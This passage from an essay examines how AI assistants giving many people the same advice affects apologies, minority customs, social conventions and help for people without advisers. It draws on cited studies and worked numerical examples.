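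For now, the main danger is misplaced trust. In the example, a recipient who doesn't suspect AI still believes there is an 80% chance that a thoughtful apology is sincere, when the true figure is 54%. If she finds out that the sender used AI, he may be worse off than if he had written something clumsy himself. *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* (Claessens, Veitch and Everett, 2025) reports six studies with 3,935 British participants, who thought worse of people who used AI for love letters, apologies and wedding vows than of those who used it for practical tasks such as writing code. Participants saw people who used AI for personal messages as less caring and less trustworthy, even if those people were honest about it.

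*ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text* (2026) gives an extreme example. The writer Stephen Anderson had ChatGPT draft an apology to his wife, then had it write a "heartfelt reply" to her answer. His essay about the exchange ends, half-jokingly, with "I love you too, ChatGPT".

If words become less convincing, people may rely more on actions. Halperin, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Toward An Understanding of the Economics of Apologies*, tested apologies on 1.5 million Uber customers whose rides had been late. The most effective apology included a coupon for a future trip, and some apologies were worse than sending nothing. Although these apologies came from a company, research on personal apologies also suggests that cost matters. Szanton (2025) cites evidence that promising to "make it up" to someone predicts forgiveness better than six other responses, including admitting fault. However,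 Ohtsubo and Higuchi, in *Apology Cost Is More Strongly Associated With Perceived Sincerity Than Forgiveness*, found that a costly apology does more to make a person seem sincere than to win forgiveness.

People may also compete in warmth. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) warns that everyone may have to write ever more affectionate messages to get the effect a plain one used to have.

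Most of this loss occurs because apologies take less effort to write, not because they become more alike. If an assistant wrote an original apology for every user, recipients would still learn little about who was sorry. Similar wording might even help recipients recognize when AI wrote an apology.

Assistance also helps some people who are truly sorry. In the example, 20% of them couldn't write a thoughtful apology on their own, and assistance reduced that to 5%. Wojtowicz and DeDeo acknowledge that requiring people to prove themselves through effort can put some at a disadvantage, and that losing such a test may sometimes leave everyone better off.

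### Minority customs

A custom that depends on several people can become unusable long before everyone abandons it. For example, an aunt can settle a quarrel only if both sides accept her authority. If 90% of people in a community accept the custom, two people chosen at random will both accept it 81% of the time. That falls to 49% if 70% accept it, and to 25% if half do. Someone who still wants to settle a quarrel this way may be unable to because the other side doesn't accept the custom.

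Assistants could start such a decline by recommending something else to people who don't mention the custom, even if they never criticize it. The individualist lean found in the audit of ten countries could have this effect. A custom with millions of followers can probably survive this, but one that a few thousand migrant families keep up in a new country might not.

Customs also show who belongs to a group. Wojtowicz and DeDeo describe how people prove they belong to a subculture by knowing facts and ways of speaking that take a long time to learn. If anyone can get these from an assistant, knowing them is no longer strong evidence of membership, and members may lose a way of recognizing each other.

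But customs matter because of the people who live by them, and some of those people want to give them up. A young woman whose relatives all expect her to accept an arranged marriage may get her first independent advice from an assistant. If she refuses, the custom loses a follower because she has gained a choice. The real loss comes when an assistant has no information about a custom or makes it seem backward, and people therefore abandon it when they would have preferred to keep it.

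### Who decides what is normal

A few companies now influence what a great many people regard as reasonable behavior. This would be a concern even if all their advice were good, because users didn't elect these companies, can't easily see when the advice changes, and may not notice its influence. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people lack freedom if someone has unchecked power over them, even if that person never abuses it.

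Churches, broadcasters and newspaper columnists have also shaped manners without anyone electing them, and a dissatisfied user can switch assistants more easily than a villager could switch priests. Companies also publish some of the rules their models are supposed to follow, whereas many families have never set theirs out. But switching protects people only if another company's assistant gives different advice, and the evidence on values and norms suggests that assistants from different companies often give similar advice.

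More varied advice wouldn't necessarily solve the problem of power. A company that deliberately encouraged rich people to stand up for themselves and poor people to keep quiet would increase variety, but its influence would be more objectionable than if it gave everyone the same advice.

### Conventions and shared expectations

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described asking people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two couldn't communicate. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. They succeeded because they made the same choice, and a more original choice would have lowered their chance of meeting.

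The philosopher David Lewis built on this in *Convention* (1969). Roughly, a convention is a regular way of behaving that people follow because they expect others to follow it, although a different one would have worked as well. If a phone call cuts out, it doesn't matter which person calls back, as long as the other waits. Manners include many rules like this, such as how soon to answer an invitation, or whether "no gifts" really means no gifts.

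The made-up quarrel shows how people can understand each other better when their behavior varies less. Without shared advice, two people picked at random favor the same way of handling an insult 30% of the time. If 60% of people move to a private talk, the figure rises to 55%. A sister-in-law who would have asked for a private talk herself is less likely to take the request as hostile.

This gain isn't automatic. For Lewis, people must also know that others follow the convention, and people who consult assistants privately may not realize that others have received the same advice. Misunderstandings can even become more common when only some people follow the advice. If everyone in a family lets insults pass and half of them then start raising them privately, the chance that two members would handle an insult the same way falls from 100% to 50%, and it recovers only as the rest of the family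 switches.

### Better conduct and advice for people who had none

A society sometimes benefits when nearly everyone adopts the same new behavior, as when Chinese families stopped binding their daughters' feet. In one rural area, the share of girls with bound feet fell from 99% in 1889 to zero in 1919, according to the political scientist Gerry Mackie (1996). Families had bound their daughters' feet because they believed that nobody would marry them otherwise, so a family that stopped alone risked leaving its daughters unmarried. Reformers solved this by organizing parents to promise together that they would neither bind their daughters' feet nor let their sons marry women with bound feet. The change was an enormous improvement, even though nearly everyone behaved alike both before and after it.

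If assistants consistently discouraged people from hitting their partners or children, that sameness would also be a gain. Jensen and Oster's study of Indian villages suggests that a shared source can change attitudes to wife-beating. Some evidence also suggests that AI models detect danger more reliably than strangers online do, as Olmo did in the study of advice styles. But the models that van Nuenen tested were less likely than forum commenters to recommend leaving controlling partners, and people who share an adviser are all exposed to its weaknesses.

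The benefits are greatest for people who have nobody else to ask, such as someone who has just moved to a new country or whose partner has cut her off from her friends. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 couples have no adviser and make the wrong choice 30% of the time, while the other 800 have independent advisers who are wrong 10% of the time. An assistant is also wrong 10% of the time but gives every couple the same answer.

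| Who uses the assistant | Average number of couples who go wrong | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 140 | 11 |
| Only the 200 without an adviser | 100 | 61 |
| All 1,000 | 100 | 300 |

All of the gain comes from the 200 couples who had no adviser. When the other 800 switch too, they get no better advice on average, and the risk of a mass error becomes five times as large. In reality, an assistant may give better advice than some people's friends.

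AI can hurt people without connections as well as help them. Wojtowicz and DeDeo give the example of a student in a poor country who writes a thoughtful email to a distant professor. Such an email used to prove that the student was able and motivated, but now anyone can produce one with AI. A student at a famous university has other ways to prove the same thing. An assistant that gives an isolated person good advice on approaching strangers may also make those strangers less willing to believe what she writes.

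### Which kinds of conduct benefit from sameness

For many decisions, advice needs to fit the person, and variety alone doesn't ensure that. Suppose leaving is the right choice for 30% of people who ask whether to end an unhappy marriage. An adviser who tells everyone to stay is right 70% of the time. One who recommends leaving to a random 30% and staying to the rest gives more varied advice but is right only 58% of the time. An adviser who judges each person's situation correctly 80% of the time does better than both. Advice that varies only with how people word their questions is closer to the random kind.

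The table sorts kinds of conduct by what happens when people act alike.

| Kind of conduct | Example | Effect of acting alike |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Who calls back after a dropped call | Helps, once most of the people involved follow the same convention |
| Avoiding serious harm | Never hitting a partner or child | Helps, if the shared rule is right |
| Personal fit | Whether to end a marriage | Harms people whose situation is unusual |
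| Open questions | How to rebuild trust after an affair | Harms, because people share mistakes and try fewer alternatives |
| Competition | Opening messages on a dating app | Removes the advantage of a good tactic |
| Signals | Apologies and wedding vows | Makes familiar words less convincing, though most of the damage comes from how little they cost |
| Group customs | Asking an elder to settle a quarrel | Harms members who wanted to keep the custom |

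Many real decisions belong in more than one row. How the woman responds to her sister-in-law is partly a matter of coordination, since a private talk goes better if both women see it as normal. It is also a matter of fit, because some sisters-in-law would apologize and others would tell the whole family. If her husband's relatives have always taken quarrels to his grandmother, custom matters too, and an assistant can't take that into account unless she thinks to mention it.
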